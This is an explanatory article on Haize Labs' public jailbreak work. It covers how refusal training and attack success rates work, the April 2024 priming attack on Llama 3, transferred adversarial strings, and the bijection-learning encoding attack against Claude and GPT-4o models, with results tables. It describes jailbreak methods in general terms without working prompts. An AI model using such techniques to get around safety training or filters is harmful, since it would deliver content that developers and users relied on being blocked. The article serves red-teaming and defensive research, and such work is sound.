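# Haize Labs' public jailbreak demonstrations against frontier AI models and their reception

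## Who made the demonstrations, and what is a jailbreak?

Haize Labs was a New York start-up that tested artificial intelligence (AI) systems by attacking them. Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li founded it in early 2024, and Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company, bought it in September 2026. Before the acquisition, it sold its testing to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and published demonstrations of how easily an attacker could get leading language models to break their own safety rules. The best known, published in April 2024, was of Meta's Llama 3 model. How much such a demonstration proves depends on what the developer had trained the model to do and how the attacker counted successes.

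### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The training text includes material on fraud, weapons and abuse, so a model that has had only this first stage of training will often help with a harmful request as readily as with a harmless one. Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models* recounts that testers got an early version of GPT-4 to explain money laundering and write hate speech, and that OpenAI printed those answers in its GPT-4 report beside the public version's replies to the same prompts.

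Much of that difference comes from refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer collects such requests, pairs them with refusals (or has people rate the model's answers and rewards the safer ones), and adjusts the model's parameters until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. Haize Labs described the standard procedure at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as an attempt to "bake in" defensive behaviour in response to attacks. Tang told Sherwood News that at most companies this training comes towards the end of the process. Training at that stage changes what the model is likely to write but does not reliably remove what it learned earlier, so a request that looks unlike the training examples may still get an answer.

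A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. 404 Media's *APpaREnTLy THiS iS hoW yoU JaIlBreAk AI* traces the word's popularity to the practice of removing software restrictions from iPhones. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2025) defines a jailbreak slightly more broadly, as something that gets past a system's "safety guardrails". These guardrails can include a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. An input may defeat the refusal training and still fail because a classifier blocks the answer.

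In January 2024, Haize Labs published a harsh criticism of commercial content-moderation services. In February, it wrote that simple, lightweight classifiers defeated most of the automated attacks then in the research literature. These claims could both be true, since a filter may catch the odd-looking strings that an algorithm produces but miss harmful content in ordinary prose. Still, the February claim means that a jailbreak of a model without a classifier is weak evidence about a product that has one.

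### Red-teaming by hand and by machine

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots* explains that the name comes from exercises in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends, and that computer security adopted these exercises long before chatbots existed.

In manual red-teaming, people write the attacks. The DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas hosted a very large red-teaming exercise in August 2023. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that about 2,200 people attempted 21 challenges against eight models, and that common social-engineering tactics, the tricks fraudsters use on people, were enough to get past the guardrails. OpenAI hires smaller teams with expert knowledge. Sherwood News describes dozens of paid testers from fields such as nuclear weapons,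 disinformation and healthcare. A chemist can tell whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous or merely alarming. Manual red-teaming is laborious, however, because each request may take many rounds of rewording and checking.

In automated red-teaming, a program does the rewording. Haize Labs called it a search through the "combinatorially infinite" space of language for a prompt that works. The program starts from a harmful request and a candidate prompt, sends the prompt to the model, and scores the result. It then alters the prompt, keeps the alterations that raise the score, and repeats until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. One common score is the probability that the model will begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that does so is more likely to go on to the harmful content. University of Stirling's *Jailbreaking Presentation* takes this explanation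 from a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published one of the first such programs in July 2023. According to Haize Labs' summary, it convincingly broke Vicuna, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), and partly broke Meta's Llama 2. Its prompts looked like nonsense to people, but some also worked on closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. This was an early universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many harmful requests without being adapted to each one.

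In practice, manual and automated jailbreaking overlap. Brian Huang of Haize Labs said in a September 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Red Teaming o1 Part 1/2*, that many of the company's attacks began with an idea someone had explored on weaker models, or with the intuition of people who had spent long hours talking to models in strange situations. The team then turned the idea into an algorithm.

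Huang's colleague Aidan Ewart described how this worked on o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just released. Haize Labs had access to the model for around a month, connected its programs to OpenAI's programming interface and let them run. The company tested for many kinds of general misuse, including fraud, illegal activity, misinformation and sexual content. It left advanced chemistry and biology to manual testers with relevant training, and Ewart said such knowledge was not the company's strength.

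### How testers count a success

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of a fixed set of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer:

ASR = harmful answers ÷ requests tried

An attack that obtains harmful answers to 60 out of 100 requests has an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. Both counts depend on choices the tester makes.

A judge, either a person or another model, decides which answers are harmful. Huang said in the podcast that Haize Labs also checked results by hand, because model judges "are not particularly accurate, and they can fail in weird ways". Even modest errors change the reported success rate a good deal. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 20 requests out of 100, and the judge recognises 95% of the successes but also counts 10% of the failures as successes. The tester will report 27%, from 19 real successes and 8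 false ones. False successes make up a larger share of the reported rate when the true rate is lower.

A judge can also be right that the model complied but overstate the harm. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, as summarised in the Stirling slides, Nikolic and colleagues tested jailbreaks on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and measured how far a model's performance fell when a jailbreak got it to answer. The drop varied widely between techniques and was no smaller for more capable models. Some answers that a judge counts as harmful would therefore be of little use to anyone who tried to act on them.

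The attack budget is the number of attempts the tester allows per request before the attack counts as failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attack that works 2% of the time on a single try would succeed on about 87% of requests with 100 tries. Real requests differ in difficulty and real attempts resemble one another, so the actual success rate rises more slowly, but retrying is still a serious attack method. 404 Media reported on work by Anthropic and several universities that keeps varying a prompt until a harmful answer appears. Retrying also gives the judge more chances to make an error. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would, over 100 independent attempts per request, report a success on about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

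The threat model is the set of assumptions about what the attacker can see, control and spend. An attacker can see nearly everything about an open-weight model. They can calculate how each change to a prompt shifts the answer, retrain the model, or write the opening words of its reply for it to continue, which is known as priming or prefilling. With a closed model, they can usually only send text and read the reply, while the developer can add classifiers, limit the number of requests and close accounts.

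Official testers do not all get the same access. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast and tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, recalled a low limit on requests and a rule against automated testing. Haize Labs ran its automated programs on o1 for weeks, apparently under neither restriction. An attacker can sometimes get around a lack of access by developing a prompt on an open-weight model and then trying it on a closed one. Tang attributed the success of these transfers to similarities in the models' training data and design. Ewart expected them to work less often as the leading developers' data diverged from everyone else's.

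An attack success rate also depends on which requests are tested. A rate measured on fraud and misinformation, as in the o1 work, doesn't show how often a model would help with biological weapons. A rate from one version of a model also doesn't carry over to the next, and versions can change quickly. A GPT-4o tester told Sherwood News of working through five or six in three months. Two rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same requests, judge, budget and access, and headline figures are seldom reported with all four.

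### The company, from founding to sale

Tang studied mathematics and computer science at Harvard and worked there on adversarial robustness, the study of how systems behave under deliberate attack. He then won a place on Stanford's doctoral programme but gave it up to start a business, according to *Leonard Tang*, a speaker profile from the conference organiser AI Engineer. The other two founders were also Harvard graduates, according to Best of AI's *Haize Labs is using algorithms to jailbreak leading AI models* (2024), a summary of a VentureBeat article.

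Tang said in the podcast that the company started in January 2024, but AI Engineer's *Haize Labs* puts the founding in 2023. Tang's date is preferable because Tang was there, but some of the work probably began earlier, since the company's blog has a finished piece of research from 10 January.

Explaining the venture to Sherwood News, Tang said that "you could not take the frontier labs at their face value" when they called a model the best and safest, and that models needed an outside tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". Yet OpenAI paid Haize Labs to red-team GPT-4o, and Anthropic was also a customer, as Tang confirmed in the same article. A firm that sells testing can also benefit from published proof that models need it. Both facts are reasons to check how the company counted its results, though neither makes a result wrong.

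Paid work also stays largely out of sight. OpenAI usually asks its testers to sign non-disclosure agreements, Sherwood News reports, and Huang declined to describe the methods that Haize Labs had used on o1. Outsiders could examine the public releases much more closely. The main ones from 2024 were these, with dates from the company's blog index except for the Llama 3 release, which the index omits:

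- 10 January: *Content Moderation APIs are Really, Really Bad*, a criticism of services that screen text for harmful content, such as the free one from OpenAI.
- 24 February: *Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard*, which compares models by how well they withstand attack. Haize Labs built it with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and complained in the announcement that many published attacks were too contrived to turn up in real use.
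- 28 March: *Making a SOTA Adversarial Attack on LLMs 38x Faster*, on a quicker version of the Carnegie Mellon program.
- April: the jailbreak of Llama 3.
- 26 August: *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, on an attack that disguises requests in an encoding.
- 27 October: *Automated Multi-Turn Red-Teaming with Cascade*, on attacks that unfold over a whole conversation instead of a single prompt.

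Four of these six appeared before most people had heard of the company. It launched publicly in June 2024 with a video about a bad day to be a language model. Labenz guessed that the video was the one thing most listeners would know about the company. Best of AI's summary from that month credits the company with jailbreaking dozens of models that handled text, audio, images, video and code, and already lists Anthropic as a client.

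Funding followed within weeks. Tang said in September that the venture capital firm General Catalyst had provided seed funding over the summer, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs as buyers. Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a job-board profile, puts the seed round at $12.5 million. It also carries a report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr of a $100 million valuation, but that figure is less certain because, according to another article on the same profile, no primary source had verified a valuation. In December 2024 Haize Labs announced that its automated red-teaming had helped AI21 prepare its Jamba model for business use.

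The business then moved away from the frontier developers. By 2026, AI Engineer described Haize Labs as a builder of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) for large companies, with adversarial testing as one of several components. *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Nichols, 2026) lists Air Canada, Deloitte and Epic Games among its customers, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions work for family restaurants and immigration law firms.

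Beacon announced its purchase of Haize Labs on 17 September 2026 without disclosing the terms. It then owned 45 software companies, whose customers ranged from campgrounds to construction firms. *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Haize Labs team became Beacon's Applied AI Research Group, with Tang as vice president of AI research, and that Li also joined Beacon. General Catalyst, an investor in Haize Labs, had also led Beacon's $225 million funding round in June (Dina, 2026, *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*).

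Dina does not mention Liu in the account of the sale. AI Engineer and Best of AI name Liu as a co-founder but give no other title or duties. An article on the Simplify profile about the company's 2026 team page names only Tang and Li as co-founders. There is no record of whether Liu had left by then, or when. The views that the press and the podcast attribute to Haize Labs are those of Tang, Huang and Ewart.

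## What did the Llama 3 release show?

In April 2024 Haize Labs showed that anyone running Llama 3 on their own machine could often get past its refusals by writing the first words of its answer, a technique called priming. Other researchers had already published the technique, and people with that much access had more thorough ways to remove the refusals. Haize Labs proposed that priming works because language models cannot reflect on what they are saying, but most of the later evidence counts against this explanation.

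### Meta's claims and Haize Labs' reply

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 as an open-weight model in two sizes. In *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3*, published the same day, Meta (2024) said that internal and external experts had red-teamed the model, and that it had run automated and manual tests in areas such as weapons, cyber attacks and child exploitation. Where the tests exposed weaknesses, Meta did more refusal training, then tested again. Llama 2 had sometimes refused innocent questions, such as how to kill a computer program, so Meta also trained Llama 3 to tell these apart from dangerous ones.

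Meta did not present this training as sufficient protection. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Meta Llama 3*, Meta (2024) advised developers to filter all of the model's inputs and outputs, and it released a safeguard classifier, Llama Guard 2, for them to use. Meta's own chatbot, Meta AI, had filters on both inputs and outputs. However, Meta gave no attack success rate in either post and did not say what kind of attacker the training should withstand.

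Haize Labs published its demonstration within days of Llama 3's release. According to The Decoder's *A simple trick makes Meta's Llama 3 model go rogue*, the company first showed Llama 3 refusing a harmful request. It then primed the model with the start of a compliant answer, and the model often continued it. Another model with weaker refusal training could produce these openings, so nobody had to write them by hand.

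Longer openings worked more often, up to a point. Llama 3 might still refuse after a very short one, and after an excessively long one it produced a warning about the amount of text and then refused. The Decoder reproduced Haize Labs' chart of this trend, but the article does not state how many requests the company tried, who or what judged the answers, or how many attempts it allowed. The trend is credible because academic researchers found the same in other models both before and after, but without those details the rates cannot be compared with anyone else's.

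The demonstration got around Llama 3's safety training by writing the start of the model's answer, but it did not test Meta's filters. Someone using Meta AI through WhatsApp has no evident way to write the start of an answer, but anyone who downloads Llama 3 can do so and can also leave out the filters.

### Why priming works

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and picks each according to everything that precedes it, including the answer so far. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

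p(answer | request) = p(w₁ | request) × p(w₂ | request, w₁) × p(w₃ | request, w₁, w₂) × …

Refusal training can make this product tiny by shrinking only the first few factors. To use invented numbers, suppose that after training, the probability that a model continues an unwanted answer instead of switching to a refusal is 0.01 at the first word, 0.3 at the second, 0.6 at the third, 0.9 at the fourth, and 1 from then on. An attacker who writes the first words removes their factors from the product.

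| Words the attacker writes | Factors that remain | Chance of the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.6 × 0.9 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 90% |

This model completes a harmful answer nine times out of ten when someone supplies the first three words, but answers fewer than two in a thousand harmful requests sent on their own. A tester who only sends requests would therefore think it very safe.

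Two months after the Haize Labs release, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) reported finding this pattern in real models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with versions of the same models without refusal training. At each token in a set of harmful answers, they measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed. The difference was large over the first few tokens and small after that.

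They also ran the experiment in reverse, giving models without refusal training the first words of a refusal. Llama 2 without that training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. When its reply began with the most effective phrase, a few words of apology, the rate fell to 2.1%, nearly the same effect as refusal training.

Finally, they primed the trained Llama 2 with the beginnings of harmful answers. Five tokens raised the attack success rate from almost nothing to 42%, and forty raised it to 57%. Haize Labs reported the same trend for Llama 3. Most of the rise came from the first few tokens, as one would expect if training had changed little of the model's output beyond them.

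Qi and colleagues traced the weakness to how developers train models. People who write example answers do not naturally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the model sees no such examples. In a later stage, the developer scores the model's own answers. By then the model nearly always opens with a refusal, so it rarely writes the half-finished harmful answer that the developer would penalize.

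Their experiments did not include Llama 3, but Meta researchers tested it later that year in *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024). They used the Carnegie Mellon attack program, which searches for a prompt that will make a model begin its answer with a chosen phrase. The program succeeded on 16% of requests to Llama 3 with the phrase that most researchers used, and on 70% with openings selected to suit the model. They concluded that the model's training did not carry over to all unfamiliar openings, and suspected that developers had trained newer models specifically against the commonly used one.

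### Does priming show that models cannot reflect?

Haize Labs drew a much larger conclusion. According to The Decoder, the company argued that the model cannot analyse what it is saying while saying it, and that this seemed "like a pretty big issue".

A successful attack cannot establish that a model is unable to detect harm in its own half-written answer, because a model that could detect it but had never been trained to stop there would fail in the same way. Developers can test between these explanations by supplying the missing training, which should achieve little if the model lacks the ability. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 a short further round of training that included 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When the attack supplied the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, its success rate dropped from 57% to 4.5% after this training.

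The company's own staff soon described models in ways that fit the training explanation better than a basic inability. In the September 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Tang said that getting a model to agree doesn't guarantee a full harmful answer, because the model will often correct itself and refuse to continue. Huang said there were "really easy mitigations" for priming, and described one that raises the probability of an apology at every position in the answer, so that the model can interrupt itself midway. They were talking about models in general and did not withdraw the Llama 3 result.

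Zhu and colleagues saw a less obvious kind of correction in newer models, including Llama 3. When the researchers forced the standard agreeable opening, the models often gave incomplete or irrelevant answers. One reply to a request about planting a bomb gave advice on planting seeds.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds evidence from the models' internal activity. Its experiment interrupts an answer at various points, inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and examines the activity at that marker. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more easily a simple classifier could tell it from a harmless one. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer, so the models had information about the harm that barely surfaced during normal writing.

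That last detail is the best support for Haize Labs' view, and a narrow version of the claim is still correct. Llama 3, as Meta released it, did not reliably check its answers while producing them. But Haize Labs had no good grounds for saying that the model could not do so. Priming also does not test whether a model "understands" its words, a question The Decoder raised as well.

### How much was new?

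Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues had already used this method against Llama 2 and Vicuna in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (December 2023). They too had a second model write the openings and found that going further into the answer helped. On the smaller Llama 2 model, openings that only stated agreement produced harmful answers to 35% of 485 requests, compared with 91% for openings that also began the substance of the answer.

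One author produced those figures by reading the answers. Llama Guard, the automatic judge in the same study, gave 66% for the second figure, apparently because it classified apologetic phrases as refusals even when harmful content surrounded them. Zhu and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction, with common judges giving a success rate of nearly 40% on one model when the true rate was 10%. The press account of the Llama 3 release does not identify a judge, so its rates could be too high or too low.

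Both groups also doubted how useful the answers were. Vega and colleagues noted that it was easy to get a harmful answer but much harder to get a good one, since some answers were very general and others might be wrong. Zhu and colleagues said that none of the models they attacked gave materially harmful information that wasn't already on the wider internet. The Llama 3 demonstration is therefore good evidence that the model's refusals were weak, but not that the model would have made anyone more dangerous in 2024.

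Haize Labs tried an existing attack on a new model. Meta, one of the largest developers, released Llama 3 with an extensive account of its safety work four months after Vega and colleagues described the attack, and the attack still worked. Meta either had not trained against priming or had not done so broadly enough, which outsiders could learn only by trying the attack.

For a determined attacker, though, the demonstration changed little. Anyone who has a model's weights can quickly remove its refusals by retraining it. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a small set of harmful examples, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1.5% to 88% within a few steps. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues did the same to three closed models that customers could retrain and to a Llama model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had adapted. Before retraining, the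 models refused almost everything and none scored above 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, they all scored above 80%.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) compared priming with using versions of three models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. The two approaches obtained harmful answers about equally often, as long as the attacker could try many different openings. An automatic judge of answer quality usually rated the primed answers better for OpenAI's open-weight model, but usually rated the edited versions' answers better for two models from Alibaba.

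Priming's main advantage is ease. It needs no training data and no computing power beyond what it takes to run the model, so people who couldn't retrain a model can still use it. It is also an option where a hosting service lets customers write the start of an answer but not alter the model. Anthropic offered such a feature for Claude at the time as a way to steer its replies, and Qi and colleagues pointed out that attackers could exploit it.

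### Ways to close the gap

The most direct remedy is to train models to refuse partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues cut harmful answers off at random points, attached a refusal to each, and trained a model on the results, mixing in ordinary instructions to keep it useful. The model's helpfulness fell only slightly, with its answers beating a reference model's 49.5% of the time on a standard test, down from 51.8%. The success rate of the Carnegie Mellon attack fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests, which makes sense because that attack works by getting the model to start its answer agreeably. The extra training did not stop people from retraining the model on harmful data.

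Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of this training with a standard one on three models. The staged version suppressed the text of a harmful answer 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, and the models resisted priming better. Unfamiliar openings are the harder test for such training, given what Zhu and colleagues found in Llama 3.

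As Vega and colleagues had observed, a company that runs its own model can simply block priming altogether by accepting the user's text only as a request and never as part of the answer. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, does not support prefilling. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's changelog, reports the same for later Claude models. Anthropic's notes give no reason, so safety may not have been the motive, but the change blocks the direct form of the attack.

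Meta could not do the same for Llama 3, because whoever runs an open-weight model can write the start of its answer. Meta had defended openness by arguing that outside scrutiny and fixes usually make open-source software safer. Haize Labs provided that scrutiny within days. Fixes are harder to deliver, because a developer can publish a better-trained version but cannot recall the copies people already have. Newer releases have not solved the problem. Priming still obtained harmful answers from all 50 open-weight models that Struppek and colleagues tested, and from the three smaller ones that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested in *Sockpuppetting*, although some models resisted it much better than others.

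## What did Haize Labs claim about closed models?

Haize Labs launched publicly in June 2024 with examples of well-known closed models breaking their own rules, but published neither success rates nor a repeatable method. Later that year, three of its researchers published a paper with both. Their attack got harmful answers from all five closed models they tested, succeeding on 59% to 86% of requests when allowed 20 to 40 attempts at each. They also argued that more capable models are more vulnerable to this kind of attack, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

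### The June 2024 launch

VentureBeat reported on the launch on 20 June 2024, and The Washington Post also covered the company, according to Best of AI. The launch video, about "a bad day to be a language model", showed jailbreaks of text, image, video, voice and code systems. According to Global Village Space's *Haize Labs*, a retelling of VentureBeat's interview with Tang, the company chose provocative examples to show why preventing harmful output matters. The company invited people to nominate models for it to attack, but ruled out requests for revenge pornography or sexual material involving children.

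An unsigned news article, *Unveiling Vulnerabilities*, says the targets included ChatGPT, the video generator Pika, the image generator Dall-E and an unnamed system for writing code. It reports that many of the tools produced violent or sexual content, gave instructions for chemical and biological weapons, or helped to automate cyber attacks. Haize Labs alerted the makers and posted its findings on GitHub.

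Outsiders could do little with that material. According to the software blog Starlog, the GitHub page did not include which models the company had tested, how often its attacks succeeded or how its programs varied the prompts. The company offered the search algorithms only through its commercial service.

A published example shows that a system failed at least once, but not how many attempts it took. Without a version number, nobody can check later whether the developer has fixed the problem. The weapons examples needed the most checking, because Haize Labs' own staff said advanced chemistry and biology were outside the company's expertise.

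The launch's general message was right, however. In May 2024, UK AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, published tests of five models from major developers. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and some gave harmful answers even when the testers made no special effort to get around the safeguards. The institute also withheld the models' names, but it was not selling a testing service.

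### A faster attack that travels badly

Labenz, the podcast host, remembered the launch as demonstrating an improved version of the Carnegie Mellon attack, a program that searches for a nonsense-looking string to add to a request. Haize Labs had announced such a version on its blog in March 2024 and said it ran at 38 times the original speed. In the September interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Tang remembered a gain of "a few orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold. The blog's figure is the better one to use because the company published it with the work itself.

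The 38-fold speedup matters to a firm that runs thousands of searches, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. It also applies only to open-weight models, because the program needs a model's parameters. An attack on a closed model therefore depends on finding a string that transfers from an open-weight one.

Haize Labs' staff acknowledged that the method was unreliable, and Tang called it "quite finicky". The program optimises a sequence of tokens, but a user can send only text, and the service may split that text into different tokens. A colleague of Tang's called the method one of the more brittle attacks because its strings are easy to spot and developers can train a model directly against them.

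Haize Labs' staff expected fewer strings to transfer to closed models, and the company's own measurements that autumn were consistent with this. Transferred strings got harmful answers to 13.1% of requests on GPT-4o-mini, 6.6% on GPT-4o and 0.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older attack, because the researchers had developed the strings on Llama Guard 3, Meta's safeguard classifier, rather than on a chatbot. Even so, there is little reason to think the faster program made closed models much easier to break.

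### The encoding attack

A practical attack on a closed model has to work by sending text and reading replies. Haize Labs announced one on its blog in August 2024. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024), a paper for the leading machine learning conference ICLR, presents the evidence. (The second author is Maximilian Li, not the co-founder Steve Li.) The attack, a universal jailbreak, teaches the model an encoding during the conversation and then uses it to disguise a harmful request, which the model answers in the same encoding. A program can generate new encodings at random, so every attempt can use a different one.

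The researchers used HarmBench, a public test set of 320 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and then people checked each one it had marked as harmful and removed the false positives. An answer counted only if it was practical, relevant, seriously harmful, factually correct and specific. For copyright requests, an attempt to reproduce the protected text was enough.

This is a strict standard, and the human check was essential because there were so many attempts per request. The human reviewers did not check the answers that GPT-4o-mini had labeled safe, so any successful jailbreaks it missed would make the reported rates slightly too low.

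For comparison, the researchers ran several older attacks on the same requests. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, use a second model to rewrite the prompt in response to the target's replies. The team also tried 11 encodings from earlier research and counted a success if any of them worked. The table gives the attack success rates, with results for the strings from the Carnegie Mellon attack in the last column.

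| Model | Attempts with new encodings | New encodings | 11 older encodings | PAIR | TAP | Transferred strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 86.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 78.1% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 | 82.1% | 39.7% | 14.3% | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 59.1% | 28.1% | 25.0% | 34.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 64.1% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 30.3% | 13.1% |

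The new attack did best on every model. Its smallest lead was on GPT-4o, where it beat TAP by about 25 percentage points. PAIR had as many attempts as the new attack and TAP had 58, so neither had too few. The older encodings had only 11 attempts in total, which exaggerates the new attack's lead over them. But extra attempts do not explain the whole lead, since a single try with a new encoding beat the older attacks on most models.

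All of these rates are for specific model versions that OpenAI and Anthropic have long since replaced. The paper shows how quickly such figures date. Earlier research had reported a 94% success rate for TAP on an early release of GPT-4o. When Huang and colleagues ran TAP on the August 2024 release with 50 requests, the rate was 34%. They attribute the drop to stronger safety training in the later release, although their stricter judging may account for some of it.

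### How much came from trying again

Repeated attempts more than doubled the success rate on all five models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of the HarmBench requests with six attempts and 86.3% with 20, so its success rate with a single attempt was less than 43.2%.

A 5% chance of success per independent attempt gives a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Real success rates rise more slowly, as the results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. If every request had been equally easy, a 73.8% success rate after six attempts would imply a 20% chance per attempt, and almost 99% of requests would have succeeded within 20, but about one in seven still failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet evidently resisted some kinds of request much better than others, which a single average doesn't show.

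Whether 20 attempts is a reasonable number to allow depends on the threat model. Someone who wants one particular answer can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. However, teaching the model the encoding took a prompt of 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, by the researchers' estimate. Twenty attempts at a single request could therefore mean sending up to a million tokens, which costs money and makes the attack easier to notice for a developer that monitors accounts.

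### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Huang and colleagues wrote that "more capable models are more severely jailbroken" by their attack. Tang said on the podcast, "Scale does not help. In this case, scale actually makes things worse."

The main results don't show this. GPT-4o gave harmful answers less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, even with slightly more attempts, and Claude 3 Opus did so less often than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Those gaps are only four or five points, so they could be due to chance. On the set of 50 requests, Opus failed slightly more often than Haiku (94% to 92%), but GPT-4o failed much less often than GPT-4o-mini (66% to 88%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the claim better, since it was the most capable of the three Claude models and failed most often on HarmBench. But its failure rate there was 27 points higher than that of GPT-4o, a rival model of similar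 ability, so the developer's choices probably mattered more than capability did.

The claim is based instead on a separate experiment with 35 of the HarmBench requests and six attempts at each. The researchers varied the encodings from easy to hard. At each level they measured the attack success rate and gave the model MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, in the same encoding. The attack worked best at intermediate difficulty. The models tended to recognise and refuse harmful requests when the encoding was very easy, and they produced gibberish when it was too hard for them.

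The researchers then compared these peaks within each model family. The more capable model had the higher peak success rate and also scored higher on the exam at that peak. They saw the rise and fall in the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, but not in Google's Gemini models, where the attack kept improving as the encodings got easier.

This is weak evidence for a general law. With 35 requests, each one accounts for almost three percentage points, so a handful of answers could change a ranking. The small number of attempts may also matter. A weaker model garbles more of its answers, so an attacker may need more attempts to get a usable one, and with 36 or 40 attempts the attack could succeed as often on the weaker model. That would reconcile the experiment with the main results, but the paper does not test it. The researchers could afford to tune the attack thoroughly only on the cheaper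 models, so a better-tuned attack might have worked better on the expensive ones, which would strengthen their case.

Good evidence supports the narrower claim that a model able to learn harder encodings is open to attacks that would only confuse a weaker one. The researchers expected this to continue, because they could already devise encodings that no 2024 model could follow but a later one might. The later model would not necessarily be easier to jailbreak overall, since its developer may also have improved its defences.

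Tang's colleagues gave some of the contrary evidence in the same interview. One said that increased capability does seem to bring some safety "for free", and another cited research in which larger models needed less training to resist the Carnegie Mellon attack. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that this attack succeeded less often on larger models. They compared only three models, with about 0.5 billion, 1 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each came from a different developer, so size was not the only difference.

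The two findings are compatible because the attacks work differently. The encoding attack requires the model to learn something difficult, which more capable models do better. The Carnegie Mellon attack doesn't depend on that skill, so greater capability doesn't help the attacker. Neither attack can show how vulnerability in general changes with capability.

### What the encoding does to the answers

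The attack also makes models less competent. Their exam scores fell steadily as the encodings became harder, and at the hardest settings even Claude 3.5 Sonnet could no longer handle the encodings.

Huang and colleagues based their explanation of the attack on this. A model under attack has to translate, compose an answer and recognise harmful content all at once. They suggest that a hard translation uses so much of the model's limited computation that it gets worse at composing an answer and at recognising harmful content, which would lead it to refuse. They call this "computational overload". An older explanation is that refusal training never covered text of this kind.

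Their results fit both accounts, because a harder encoding is also less like anything in the refusal training. As with priming, extra refusal training could help tell the two accounts apart. Training on many invented encodings should protect a model well against new ones if the problem is a gap in its refusal training, but much less well if the model is overloaded. A Haize Labs researcher acknowledged on the podcast that the team had shown a correlation but had not yet worked out the cause.

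The loss of competence also limits how dangerous the answers are. Huang and colleagues suggested that a stronger model, once jailbroken, would give more expert help with harmful tasks, which is plausible because it starts from a higher level. But *The Jailbreak Tax*, by Nikolic and colleagues, found that more capable models lost no less performance. Haize Labs' human reviewers insisted on correct and specific answers, which will have excluded the worst nonsense but doesn't show how close the remaining answers came to what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do in plain English.

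### Would a filter have stopped it?

In February 2024 Haize Labs wrote that simple classifiers defeated most published attacks, so its researchers had good reason to try the new attack against a filtered system. They built one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target and a second model checking both the incoming conversation and the target's answer. They expected a filter less capable than the target to fail because it could not read the encoding.

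They tried three models as the filter, with six attempts per harmful request, and also sent 100 harmless requests through each system:

- GPT-4o-mini lowered the attack success rate by 9 percentage points and blocked 12% of the harmless requests.
- Claude 3 Haiku lowered it almost to zero but blocked 96% of the harmless requests.
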